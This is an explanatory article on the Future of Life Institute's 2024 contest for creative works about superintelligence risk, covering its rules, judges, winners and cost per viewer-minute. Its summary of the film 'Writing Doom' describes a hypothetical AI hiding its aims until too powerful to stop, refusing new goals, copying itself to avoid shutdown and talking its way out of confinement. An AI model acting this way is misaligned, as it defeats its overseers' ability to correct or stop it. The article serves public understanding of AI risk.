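# Superintelligence Imagined: the Future of Life Institute's 2024 creative contest on AI risk

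## What the contest asked for, who could enter and what it paid

Superintelligence Imagined was a creative contest on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns, funds work and advises on policy about extreme risks from technology, ran it from May to October 2024. Entrants made films, games, comics, stories, posters and websites meant to explain to the public what superintelligence is and why it might be dangerous. FLI received more than 180 entries and awarded six of them a total of $70,000. The largest prize, $20,000, went to Suzy Shepherd for her short film "Writing Doom".

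### The institute and its motive

According to its *About us* page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began in 2014 as a volunteer group under its co-founder Victoria Krakovna and grew to a staff of more than twenty. It is best known for a March 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Before the contest, FLI had also produced *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons.

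FLI's money comes largely from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who made it a major gift without conditions in 2021. Part of the gift became an endowment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024 on an income of about $85,000 and took the difference from the endowment. The contest's prizes came to about 0.4% of that year's spending, excluding the staff time spent on the contest.

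FLI ran the contest as an advocate for slowing frontier AI development. Four days before entries opened, the Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) called for a pause on frontier AI experiments and a moratorium of at least 15 years on developing superintelligence. The paper listed, among FLI's work towards those ends, media that "illustrate artificial superintelligence and its implications to drive public awareness", a description that closely fits the contest.

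### The brief

In the contest brief on its *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) defined a superintelligent AI system as one that outperforms even the most expert humans "across a very wide range of cognitive tasks". The definition is based on performance and leaves open what such a system would want, or whether it would want anything. It also covers a group of weaker systems that outperform people only by working together. FLI wrote that developers might build a superintelligent system from scratch with new training methods, or that a less capable system might improve itself, with each improvement making the next one easier, leading to a runaway process that researchers call an intelligence explosion.

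FLI wrote that AI researchers saw a 10% chance of a system of this kind by 2027. A note beside the figure explained that the forecast was for "High-Level Machine Intelligence", the survey's term for a concept similar but not identical to FLI's.

In arguing for the contest, FLI said that large companies, including Meta and OpenAI, had recently repeated that they meant to build AI more capable than humans, and were spending heavily on it. Surveys suggested that the public was already uneasy about AI, especially where it might replace human decisions. But FLI thought people rarely discussed the basic implication in public debate: if they create a class of agents more capable than themselves in every way, they should expect to lose control "by default", leading to disempowerment and possibly extinction.

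The argument depends mostly on the step from "more capable" to "in control". A system could beat every human expert and still have no aims that conflict with ours, and much of the disagreement among experts is about how likely that is. FLI did not defend the step in the brief, but left that to a reading list that included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a long explainer from the blog Wait But Why, and an overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety.

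Later polling loosely fits the claim that the public had hardly met the idea. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. There are at least two possible explanations. Most people may never have heard the argument properly, in which case good explanatory films and comics might help, or they may have heard it and not been much moved, in which case more explanation may do little. FLI was betting on the first explanation. "Creative approaches and art are powerful tools for education here," its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said in the launch announcement carried by FAD Magazine, an art publication.

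Every entry had to help an audience the entrant chose answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" FLI asked for work that was bold and ambitious but grounded in existing research, and that could spread widely. It hoped above all to reach people who were new to these ideas.

### The earlier contest, which asked for the opposite

Two years earlier, in 2022, FLI ran a worldbuilding contest that offered up to $100,000 for detailed pictures of a good future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as a human at every task. It drew 144 teams from 44 countries, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, out of about 500 registrations, according to The Millennium Project (2022), a futures-research group whose own team won a fourth prize.

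FLI required entries to be set in 2045, in a world that was not dystopian, where AGI had existed for at least five years and there had been no major war or global catastrophe. Entrants had to work out how humanity got there. Each team had to submit much more than FLI asked for in 2024: a year-by-year timeline, two short stories about a day in someone's life, answers to a set of policy questions, such as how their world avoided an AI arms race, and a piece of art, music or video.

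FLI also had different reasons for running the Worldbuilding Contest. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre compared society to a parent, who has to imagine the dangers to a child but will raise the child badly by imagining nothing else. FLI also wanted policy ideas, new collaborators and help with its own messaging. In the announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, it gave a warning about messaging that reads oddly beside the 2024 brief: too vivid a picture of a risk can push people into an "all-or-nothing" mentality, in which they respond to the possibility of a disaster and ignore its probability. They may then turn against the technology altogether.

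By 2024, FLI was itself asking for a moratorium on superintelligence, so it no longer needed to avoid creating opposition to that technology as a side effect. The worry about possibility and probability is harder to dismiss.

### Who could enter, and with what

Entry was free and open to people of any age in any country, although a winner had to live somewhere FLI could send money. Low barriers suited a contest that was looking for people outside the field. In its launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good by evidence and reasoning, the Future of Life Institute (2024) suggested the contest to students on their summer break and to anyone who had been "sitting on" an idea. Art and design outlets passed the call on during the summer, among them Graphic Competitions and ArtInfo, as FLI noted in its newsletter Future of Life Institute's *New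 $4 million grants program!*

Entries needed an English version, presumably so that one panel could judge them all. FLI encouraged versions in other languages because it gave credit for "portability", meaning how well a work can spread to many audiences and settings without losing its effect.

Entries could be in almost any medium, including installations and other physical work, as long as the finished piece was available at a web address. FLI expected videos, animations and infographics, and said it would love to see more games, graphic novels and fiction. This let people work in the form they were good at, but it also meant the judges had to compare works as different as posters and video games.

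Teams of more than five had to write to FLI for approval. FLI gave no reason for the limit, and it can't have been strict, because one winning team had six members and one runner-up team had seven. A person could join only one team but could also enter alone. They could submit any number of works but win at most one prize.

FLI allowed AI-generated material if it improved the result. Entrants had to disclose how and where they had used it, and FLI advised them to be "strategic" about which parts to make by hand. Disclosure let the judges know which parts were AI-generated, and allowing AI material meant that FLI did not have to police a ban it would have struggled to enforce.

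FLI said the publication rules were meant to generate new material. Anything already public before the deadline was ineligible, and entrants had to keep their work private until FLI announced the winners. Work made before the contest was eligible if it was unpublished, and the maker of one runner-up, a feature-length animation, said that part of it predated the contest. Because of the privacy rule, a video finished in June could not be shown publicly until late October.

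Entrants kept their copyright but granted FLI a worldwide, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to host and distribute their work, whether or not it won. FLI promised to show the winners and runners-up on its site indefinitely. From the autumn, it also used the licence to present one winning work in each edition of its monthly newsletter, such as *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*. The newsletter then had more than 43,000 subscribers. Works on the contest page had to be free to view, but creators could sell a game or book elsewhere and give FLI a free demo.

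### Dates and money

FLI opened the contest on 31 May 2024 and closed it on 31 August. The judges finished in October, and FLI announced the results on the 25th. Entrants had three months, which is ample time for a short story but tight for an animated film or a playable game.

| | Announced in May | Paid in October |
|---|---|---|
| Grand prize | none | 1 × $20,000 |
| Prizes | 5 × $10,000 | 5 × $10,000 |
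| Honourable mentions | $0 | 7 × $0 |
| Total | $50,000 | $70,000 |

FLI had planned for five winners and added the $20,000 grand prize after "Writing Doom" impressed it so much. If the film had simply taken one of the five planned prizes, Shepherd would have received $10,000 and the last of the other five winners nothing, so the extra money was in effect split evenly between the two. The grand prize can't have drawn anyone into the contest, because entrants working that summer didn't know about it and were offered only a small chance of winning $10,000.

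Teams had to divide their prize among all their members. An equal split would have given each member of the winning team of six about $1,670. In FLI's 2022 contest, a team of five competed for double the money because, as Aguirre said then, making teams share a fixed prize "kind of disincentivizes things". FLI dropped that arrangement in 2024, even though it wrote in its launch post that it was particularly excited to see team entries. The 2022 contest had also paid entries further down the ranking, with ten prizes of $1,000 and up to five more of $2,000 at the judges' discretion. In 2024 the seven runners-up, which FLI called honourable mentions, got a place on the website but no money.

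### Did FLI fix the answer in advance?

The brief asked how superintelligence might threaten humanity. FLI told entrants that conveying the risks mattered most in the judging and that works weak on this were "very unlikely to succeed". The obvious complaint is that FLI was paying for advocacy and calling it education, since the brief left no room to argue that superintelligence probably won't threaten humanity.

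FLI's contest paid people to tell the public something FLI already believed. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, instead offered $225,000 across six prizes for essays that might change its own views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Schukraft (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions.

FLI was open about all this. The contest's subtitle was "Creative Contest on the Risks of Superintelligence", the brief used the phrase "our view", and the call for a moratorium was on the same website. In its annual report, FLI listed the contest under communications, which it said it used "to advocate for effective governance" of technology. Entrants could therefore see FLI's position, but someone who finds one of the videos on YouTube has not read the brief, and the published rules did not require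 creators to mention the sponsor in the work itself.

FLI also required scientific accuracy and plausibility, which would have counted against an entry about killer robots with red eyes. FLI explained that an unrealistic work is unlikely to make an audience "take the issue seriously", so it wanted accuracy at least partly because accuracy persuades. But a scenario can be improbable as a whole even if every step is plausible, and FLI had warned in 2022 about confusing the two.

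The contest brief also listed three sceptical readings: Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (2022), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun's "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), and David Krueger's "A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails" (2019). Grace looks for gaps in the standard argument, for instance whether advanced systems need be strongly goal-directed at all. Zador and LeCun argue that the drive to dominate is a product of evolution and does not come with intelligence. Krueger collects the rules of thumb that lead sensible outsiders to dismiss the concern. These are serious choices, but only one of the three texts is by committed sceptics, since Grace and Krueger both take the risk seriously. FLI introduced the list by saying that the entrant's audience "may be sceptical", so the entrant might wish to address some of the objections. The readings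 were therefore there to help entrants prepare a rebuttal, which probably made the entries better but did not make the contest open-ended.

The objection's description of the contest is mostly right, and so is the reply that FLI was honest about it. The 180 or so entries aren't evidence of how worried artists or the public were, because only works that expressed worry could win.

FLI had met the same complaint from the other direction. When it announced the 2022 contest, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that entrants would reach the required happy ending by quietly assuming that AI develops slowly and is easy to control. The commenter compared it to asking, in January 2020, for optimistic stories about COVID: people would write about a milder virus, and anyone who planned around those stories would plan badly. A brief that requires danger pulls the same assumptions the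 other way. (FLI's Keep The Future Human contest of 2025 went further and asked for media conveying the messages of a single essay.)

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, which was not written about this contest, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction from AI, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn it against AI. Some of the contest's launch publicity, with its "profit-driven Big Tech companies" that are "blindly racing ahead", sounds like a search for a popular villain. The brief itself fits Ng's description of sincere concern, because FLI asked for the argument it actually believes, that AI could cause extinction. Ng, citing a large British study of such messages, says that argument has largely failed to win people over.

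## How the judges chose, and what won

### The criteria and the panel

The judges scored entries on three criteria. The first and most important was conveying the risks. On the contest page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advised entrants to research their intended audience, test a prototype on that audience and use the feedback. The second criterion was scientific accuracy and plausibility, which an entrant could meet by keeping to the known science or by telling a fictional story that could really happen. The third was accessibility and portability, for which FLI suggested steps such as making an e-book instead of a printed book or checking that a website works on a phone.

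These aims can conflict. A video full of jokes for teenagers in one country may suit them perfectly but work poorly elsewhere. FLI published no numerical weights, so outsiders can't tell how judges were supposed to balance the aims.

FLI described its nine judges as leaders in "the science and communication" of AI risks. Their expertise in communication is easier to see than their expertise in science. Emily Schwartz had run media strategy for Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower. Sofia Pires had worked in brand strategy at agencies including Ogilvy, and Ben Cumming was FLI's own communications director. Eddy Altmann, a physics graduate, was chief technology officer of Creative Conscience, a nonprofit that runs training and awards for socially minded creative work. Beatrice Erkers directed Existential Hope, a programme at the Foresight Institute that encourages people to think about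 good futures as well as bad ones.

The others came mostly from AI ethics and governance. Elise Racine, an artist and Oxford doctoral student, studied the social effects of AI. Alexis Harrell had just finished a master's degree in narrative, art and data. Both were teaching fellows in AI governance at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Justin Liang was head of compliance for Google's hardware division. Nell Watson advised standards bodies and companies on AI ethics and had written a book on the subject.

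FLI's biographies describe none of the nine judges as technical AI researchers. Such people are well placed to judge whether a newcomer will follow an explanation and keep watching, but less so to catch a subtle mistake in it. FLI did not say whether anyone else checked the entries for accuracy.

The launch text published in FAD Magazine called Aguirre a "contest judge", but he is not on the final list. FLI does not seem to have explained the change. Its launch post, *Announcing Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), named no judges, so perhaps FLI hadn't settled the panel when it wrote to the press. Without Aguirre, Cumming was the only judge who worked for FLI.

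FLI said it chose the winners by the judges' votes, but it published no scores and did not explain how the nine judges divided up more than 180 entries. It printed two judges' comments under each of the 13 works it displayed, and some pairs of judges recur, with Erkers and Liang commenting together on three works and Harrell and Pires on two. This faintly suggests that small groups each took a batch. (If two judges read each entry, each judge would have read about 40.) The pattern could also have arisen because someone at FLI picked out the most quotable remarks.

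The comments are the only public evidence of what the judges valued, and FLI chose which ones to publish. It cut passages from nine of the 26 and printed nothing about the 165 or more entries it did not display. Three comments are attributed to an Eleanor, but no judge is listed under that name. They are probably Nell Watson's, since Nell is short for Eleanor.

### "Writing Doom"

The grand prize winner, *Writing Doom*, runs for 27 minutes and takes place almost entirely in one room. Its writer and director, Suzy Shepherd, specialised in documentary shorts and factual films, and had made them for the BBC, the World Health Organization and the University of Oxford, according to her profile on the short-film site Shortverse.

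In the film, the writers of a serious British television drama about spies and future technology meet to plan their sixth season. The executives want the villain to be an artificial superintelligence (ASI), and most of the writers aren't sure what that is. The exception is Max, a newcomer who writes fan fiction about the show and is doing a PhD in machine learning. An unofficial transcript, *Writing Doom* (2026), gives the dialogue but mixes up some of the speakers.

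The setting gives Shepherd a natural way to explain a lot. To invent a villain, the writers have to know what it wants and how the heroes might beat it, so they keep asking the questions a sceptical viewer would ask. They first suggest chatbots that take people's jobs, biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. Max replies that none of these is superintelligence, and that with a real one the villain would be the intelligence itself, not whoever was using it. A colleague objects that a machine can't want anything. Gail, the show's technology consultant, answers that we also say genes "want" to survive, meaning only that they act on the world in ways that get them copied.

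The standard illustration of how an AI could have a harmful goal is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment associated with Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the world to make more of them. Shepherd uses chess instead. Max explains that training a machine to win at chess means training it to make its probability of winning as high as possible. Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, is too narrow to do anything dangerous in pursuit of that goal. A much more capable system might find that the best way to raise its chances was to seize the world's computers and electricity and use them to study more chess. Hospitals would lose power, food supplies would fail and millions would starve, even though the goal the machine was given didn't sound dangerous.

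When another writer asks how much chess there is to learn, Max mistakenly says that the game has more board states than the universe has atoms. The claim is true of possible games, but there are far fewer possible positions than atoms. The error doesn't affect the argument, and a panel without technical specialists could easily miss it.

A colleague finds the chess story far-fetched, so Max changes the goal to curing cancer, and the machine takes all the computers to test drug compounds. Then someone proposes increasing happiness. Max asks for a definition, is told "dopamine", and concludes that the machine would produce a trillion caged rats on heroin. The three versions make the point better than one could, because the writers fix the goal each time and it still goes wrong.

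They next consider the obvious safeguards. Gail says a clever machine could know what we meant and still not do it, just as we know what our genes "meant" by making us enjoy sex and invented condoms anyway. Max says we couldn't rely on watching the machine and switching it off when it misbehaves, because it would have a reason to behave well until it was too powerful to stop. AI safety researchers call this idea the treacherous turn. He compares humanity to a five-year-old who inherits a multi-billion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Every candidate is smarter than the child and knows the child is watching, and the child is likely to prefer a crook to an honest guardian, who would forbid ice cream for dinner.

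On whether we could lock up a superintelligence, Max imagines Einstein held prisoner by Neanderthals and says he would sooner or later persuade one of them to let him out. Gail says more bluntly that nobody would lock it up in the first place, because companies were already connecting their models to the internet to make them useful. In 2024 she could still add that this didn't work very well yet.

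The second half is a game the writers use to work out the plot, with one team playing humanity and the other the ASI. Team Human asks the ASI to accept a new goal, and it declines because that would not help it achieve its current one. They try to change its code by force, but it has already copied itself. They propose switching off the power everywhere, but can't say how they would persuade the whole world to do that at once against an enemy nobody can see.

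One writer complains that the other side keeps playing the "smartass card" and demands to know exactly how the machine would kill everyone. Max admits he doesn't know, but says he also doesn't know how Stockfish will beat him at chess, only that it will.

This is well constructed, because Shepherd has already used Stockfish to explain bad goals and can now use it to explain unpredictable means. It is weaker as an argument, because chess players start with equal pieces, while a new AI system would start with far fewer resources than humanity has. With enough extra pieces, even a modest player beats Stockfish. Max replies that the system would hide its aims until it had more resources. That may be right, but the argument then depends on successful deception, not on the comparison with chess.

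Shepherd still takes the objections seriously. The script includes close counterparts to all three sceptical readings listed in FLI's brief. Its repeated complaint about treating a machine as if it had human drives resembles Zador and LeCun's argument. A colleague reminds Gail that she writes columns mocking people who fear technology. She replies that dismissing such fears is a good rule of thumb but that you then have to keep thinking, which is roughly Krueger's point. Max concedes that some of the best counterarguments concern how goals form, as Grace's do, and he later calls the case for danger "really fuzzy". He also states FLI's thesis about losing control "by default" almost in the words of the brief.

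The ending is also close to FLI's policy. The writers conclude that they can't write a story about a realistic ASI because the heroes would just lose, and the producers tell them to "drop the 'super'". Max suggests setting the season in the present and making it about preventing the ASI from being built. The others add a pause in the arms race, research into how AI systems work and international agreements, though one of them would rather build a good ASI.

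Shepherd mostly keeps the film from becoming a lecture by having the sceptics raise their objections as jokes. When a writer says the machine can't initiate action, another asks whether it has ADHD. When Max says chatbots reason like undergraduates, someone asks if he has ever met one. One viewer, in *[Repost from Linkedin] Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), recommended the film to people of any background partly because its only AI researcher "does not speak technical". The YouTube comments that Pluimers (2025) collected on a personal blog, in *Writing Doom*, suggest that viewers remembered the analogies. Several commenters picked out the one about the five-year-old, or a line in which Max compares destroying humanity to cutting down a tree to make a guitar. Pluimers admired the film and chose these comments as favourites, so they are weak evidence about viewers who were bored or unconvinced.

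Two weeks after the results, Shepherd discussed making the film in a podcast episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and “Writing Doom”* (2024). The episode has about five minutes each on humour and concise writing, and more than eight on getting feedback, which FLI had asked entrants to do. Getting feedback remained hard after release. In *Seat at the Table*, a forum post about her next film, Shepherd wrote that it is always difficult to gauge a film's effect, especially on people who know little about AI, and that anecdotal reports about "Writing Doom" had been "extremely helpful". She also counted her own work among AI stories that are "doomy to the point of demotivating".

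The judges' published comments on the film contain no criticism. Altmann liked the balance between information and entertainment and thought the characters' differing views would help an audience connect. Pires praised the script and singled out the chess example.

### The other five winners

Effct, a team of six, made the only winning entry that a viewer can take in at a glance. *6 Magazine Covers from the Future* is a set of posters on a website, each an imagined cover from some point in the rise of superintelligence, with a description and a list of works cited. The team wanted to reach policymakers and technologists as well as the public. Schwartz saw that the covers would be easy to translate, print large or post on social media, which illustrates what FLI meant by portability. A cover can show a disaster but has little room to explain how it came about, so the team explained that in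 the text beside it.

Dr Waku, who runs a YouTube channel of the same name, took the opposite approach and interviewed an expert for *How AI threatens humanity, with Yoshua Bengio*. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning. Racine said the video covers the risks of misuse by people, misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its makers didn't intend) and loss of control. She thought Bengio's authority made them more credible. Altmann found the video "incredibly detailed and informative" but said a series of short videos would probably work much better.

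Zeaus Koh and Nainika Gupta made *Superintelligence: The End of Humanity or Our Golden Age?* for Young Asian Scientists, a youth-led studio. They use LEGO stop-motion, drawn animation and skits to explain what superintelligence is, how developers might reach it and what could follow. Erkers liked its personal feel, an example involving a bird and the constructive recommendations at the end. The comment signed Eleanor praised its humour.

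*The Great Plan*, a multimedia story by the German writer Karl von Wendt, who also composed its music, explains the least. A president announces a plan to an ecstatic crowd, and the people who have to carry it out begin to wonder what all the new data centres are for and why nobody may ask. Von Wendt never reveals the plan. The story is about our inability to understand a superintelligent system's decisions, so explaining the plan would have spoiled it, and Harrell liked being left to wonder. The story also shows a different way of losing control from the one in "Writing Doom", because people follow the machine for the good things it promises and no one has to be overpowered. Pires also found surveillance, inequality and authoritarian government in it.

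*ZARA MARS*, a graphic novel by Marcus Eriksen, Vanessa Morrow and Alberto Hidalgo, takes place in 2052 on a nine-month voyage home from Mars. The captain uses a "mindlink" to talk with the ship's sentient ASI, Sarvajña (Sanskrit for "all-knowing"), about values, malicious users, rogue AI and whether a superintelligence might be benevolent. The team added a discussion guide for high-school and college classes, which Harrell and Pires praised. Pires sometimes couldn't tell which character was speaking, and thought a general reader would need more help with protein folding and the Turing test.

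Harrell called the book's predictions "relatively accurate" and said that readers expect some sensationalism from a comic. If other judges reasoned that way, they held fiction to a looser standard of accuracy than documentaries. That is defensible for a spaceship, which nobody will mistake for a forecast. But readers may well come away believing that a superintelligence would be sentient, which FLI's definition doesn't require.

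### The runners-up and the judges' complaints

FLI displayed seven more works as honourable mentions.

| Work and maker | Form | Content | Judges' comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A beginner's guide to Artificial Superintelligence and why it could threaten humanity*, Ramiro Castro | Animated video | A superintelligent "Messi" pursues its goal until humanity dies out, without malice | Clear and well written; needs more examples |
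| *Beyond Control*, Michael Backlund and Alexandra Sfez | Short story in English and French | Four scientists create a runaway AI by accident; for readers aged 16 to 25 | Short, footnoted and hopeful |
| *Ctrl+Cmd*, Seven Sardines | Management game | The player runs an AI company and balances progress against its social effects | Easy to use; time-consuming; confusing scores |
| *Lethal Intelligence Guide (Part 1)*, anonymous | Animated film, 80 minutes | A crash course in how and why AI could end humanity | A "labor of love"; far too long |
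| *The Benefits and Dangers of Artificial Superintelligence*, Gavin C Raffloer and Aaron Reslink | Illustrated video, 9 minutes | How an ASI could replace, outmanoeuvre and manipulate people | Covers both sides; needs colour and polish |
| *This Is Not A Game*, Jurgen Gravestein | Retro-style quiz game | Myths, hopes and risks | Accurate and fun; should explain correct answers |
| *What Comes After the Human Era?*, Troy Bradley | Video, 34 minutes | Superintelligence against humanity's long past and one possible future | Powerful images; too long |

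Length was the most frequent complaint. Altmann struggled to stay engaged through the 80-minute *Lethal Intelligence Guide* and wanted a series of shorter videos. Liang said that the running time of *What Comes After the Human Era?* had lowered its accessibility score, and would have cut the entry to 10 or 15 minutes; Erkers suggested 7 to 12. Erkers was delighted that Raffloer and Reslink's video lasted "only 9 minutes" but still doubted that anyone would sit through it.

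Neither published comment on "Writing Doom" mentions its length, though it is only seven minutes shorter than Bradley's video. The judges seem to have minded length much less when they had characters and an argument to follow. Altmann hinted at this when he called the 80-minute film too long "for the style of animation and voice over work".

The judges also liked balance and hope, though the brief had hardly asked for either. Erkers, who directs a programme called Existential Hope, wrote of *Beyond Control*, "I also LOVE that it's not all doomy!" Liang praised the same story for its balanced debate, and Erkers liked Raffloer and Reslink's video for covering benefits as well as risks. Neither work won a prize, so a hopeful tone was evidently not enough, though Koh and Gupta's constructive ending may have helped them.

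Neither of the two games FLI displayed won prize money. The portability criterion probably counted against them. Erkers called *Ctrl+Cmd* fun but "not good for those who are not used to playing games", whereas one of the first things she liked about Bradley's entry was that it was a video. But Cumming thought the quiz format of *This Is Not A Game* was excellent for a general audience, and asked only that it explain the right answers so that players would learn more.

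Liang's criticism of *Ctrl+Cmd* was more serious. He enjoyed the game and gave it high marks for creativity and accessibility, but he couldn't work out why almost every technological advance seemed to lower the "benefit to humanity" score. He called the link between his choices and the harm they did "ambiguous, sometimes faulty", and was still confused about it when he finished. A film-maker can have a character assert that faster progress is dangerous, but game designers have to build the claim into rules that a player will test dozens of times. If the score keeps falling for no visible reason, the player learns that the designers disapprove of those choices but not why.

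## What the prize money bought, compared with grants and later contests

### Paying after the work is done

A prize pays for finished work, while a grant pays for planned work in advance. A grant-maker loses money if the film turns out badly or never appears, but in a contest the makers carry that risk. FLI saw every entry complete before it paid for any of them, so it didn't have to guess from a proposal whether 27 minutes of argument in one room would hold anyone's attention. It also didn't need to have heard of Suzy Shepherd. Grant-makers rely heavily on track records, so they struggle to find people who don't yet have one in the field.

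Entrants who don't win aren't paid for their work. With 180 entries and six prizes, the average entry had a 3.3% chance of winning money, and the prize pool came to about $389 per entry. During the summer of 2024, FLI was offering only five prizes and $50,000, which would have been about 2.8% and $278 for the same number of entries. Entrants couldn't calculate these figures at the time because they didn't know how many others were entering.

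Nobody has published a count of the hours that went into the entries. If the average entry took one week, and a week of a maker's time is worth $1,900 (roughly an annual salary of $100,000), the entrants contributed about $340,000 of labour, nearly five times what FLI paid out. Not all of that labour was wasted, since the entrants kept their copyright and could publish the work elsewhere.

In *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross (2018) studied how this kind of rivalry affects effort, using commercial logo competitions in which a client posts a loose brief, sets a prize and pays for the design it likes best. He measured originality from the content of the designs. As competition intensified, designers tried original, untested ideas instead of tweaking their earlier work, but under heavy competition they stopped putting in effort. This makes sense because a small improvement may not be enough to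 beat one good rival, which makes an untested idea worth the risk, but even that is unlikely to win against many good rivals.

FLI's entrants didn't see one another's entries while they worked, so competition could affect them only through how much of it they expected. The prospect of competing worldwide for five prizes presumably deterred some people from starting, and they aren't included in the count of 180.

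In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) examined 9,661 software contests. They found that each extra competitor lowered everyone's incentive to work hard but raised the chance that at least one person would find an exceptionally good solution. The first effect dominated when the problem was less uncertain, and the second when it was more uncertain.

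FLI's problem looks like the uncertain kind, because nobody knew in advance what sort of film or comic would make superintelligence clear to a stranger. FLI also needed a few outstanding works much more than a high average. On this reading, a large field suited the sponsor, even if it was bad for the typical entrant. But FLI's contest, with 180 entries in a dozen media, was very different from those in Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani's *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type*, an earlier version of the study, where 15 to 20 elite programmers competed directly on the same task.

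### Viewer-minutes per dollar

The most direct attempt to quantify what the prize money bought comes from a comment under a forum post. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (September 2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to publish cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety that anyone could check and change, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. They began with YouTube because the data were easiest to get. Their basic unit was the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person.

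A commenter asked how "Writing Doom" would score. The 27-minute film had 507,000 views, so if the average viewer watched a third of it, people had spent about 4.56 million minutes watching. That is 228 viewer-minutes per dollar of the film's $20,000 prize, or 65 per dollar of the whole $70,000 prize pool.

The view count is already out of date, as Shepherd (2026) gave a figure of 1.2 million in the funding application *Development time for next film project*. The share watched is a guess, and is probably too high if viewers treat the film like a podcast. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, wrote under the same post that viewers watch about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his but only 12% of his most popular podcasts.

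| Views of "Writing Doom" | Share watched | Viewer-minutes | Per dollar of its $20,000 prize | Per dollar of the $70,000 pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 507,000 | One third | 4.56 million | 228 | 65 |
| 1.2 million | One third | 10.8 million | 540 | 154 |
| 1.2 million | 12% | 3.9 million | 194 | 56 |

The first two rows show that a prize's cost per minute watched falls as long as people keep watching, so comparing a 2024 film with a video from last month favours the film.

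The last column is too low for the contest as a whole because it counts the cost of all six winners but the audience of only one. FLI's contest page gives no view counts for any of the winners. The unit is also a poor fit for some works. Effct's magazine covers, which take only a glance to view, would score almost nothing however many people saw them, and nobody has worked out how to compare a minute spent with a graphic novel to a minute of video.

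Both columns are also too high because they count only FLI's prize as the cost of the film, leaving out the time of FLI's staff and judges and the unpaid work of Shepherd and everyone else. Another commenter thought Shepherd had made the film for less than $20,000 in cash, with her time bringing the total higher. If she spent $20,000 and also worked on it for the full three months of the contest at $100,000 a year, the film cost $45,000. At 10.8 million viewer-minutes, that is 240 viewer-minutes per dollar, which is still good.

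### What to compare the figures with

Abramovitch and Chen offered benchmarks for the number of viewer-minutes a dollar buys. Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about $0.03 per 15-second view, or about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which also comes to about 8. Paying people the world's average wage of $6 an hour to watch would buy 10. None of these figures includes the cost of making the video.

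"Writing Doom" did very well compared with these. Even the lowest figure in the table is about seven times what advertising buys. The comparison slightly overstates the film's advantage, since some of its viewers were surely interested in AI already, but so are many people who see a well-targeted advertisement.

The authors also reported that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 per dollar, and it is tempting to set the film's 228 beside that and conclude that the prize was about as efficient as a good channel. This would be a mistake, because the channels' figure is in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes. To get it, Abramovitch and Chen multiplied the raw minutes by three subjective weights:

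- **Audience.** A random person anywhere in the world counts as 1. Most audiences should fall between 1 and 10, and an audience consisting only of the US president might count as a billion.
- **Fidelity.** This is how well a minute conveys an important message, compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, a YouTuber who has explained AI safety for about ten years.
- **Alignment.** This runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the rater agrees with the message. Someone who most wants viewers to change careers, and values a call for a pause half as much, gives the second message 0.5.

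The weights can change the result completely. Abramovitch gave every channel at least 2 for audience, and every channel except Miles's about 0.5 or less for fidelity. If a rater gives "Writing Doom" 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for alignment, its 154 raw minutes per dollar of the whole pool become about 309 weighted minutes. An equally reasonable rater might choose 2, 0.3 and 0.5 and get 46. Someone who thinks a pause on AI would be a disaster could give alignment a negative weight, so that each additional viewer would lower the film's score.

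Abramovitch and Chen also counted costs differently from the commenter. They included unpaid time at the creator's market rate and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors. Abramovitch argued that otherwise a creator could look efficient for a while by not taking a salary. Calculating views per dollar of prize money has the same flaw because it leaves out the creator's unpaid time.

### How far off the data were

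Trazzi replied that the post understated the watch time of his TikTok videos by a factor of ten. He also thought it overstated his costs, which he put at $8,000 rather than $24,000. With both changes, he got 389 per dollar, compared with the post's 18. Abramovitch instead raised the cost to $26,000, because Trazzi had worked for weeks before his grant began. Trazzi recalculated with that cost and got 160. He mixed up the two units, calling the 18 quality-adjusted the first time and raw the second.

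Another of Trazzi's corrections concerned FLI's podcast, which had been credited with 17 million views at a cost of $500,000. Those views were for FLI's entire YouTube channel, and about 12 million of them came from three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Trazzi counted roughly a million for the podcast. Abramovitch confirmed that he had used the whole channel's views and said the figure had a wide margin of error.

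Trazzi also warned that some podcasts buy views through advertising, so their viewer-minutes per dollar mostly reflect ad prices. Abramovitch replied that this was fine as long as the advertising counted as a cost.

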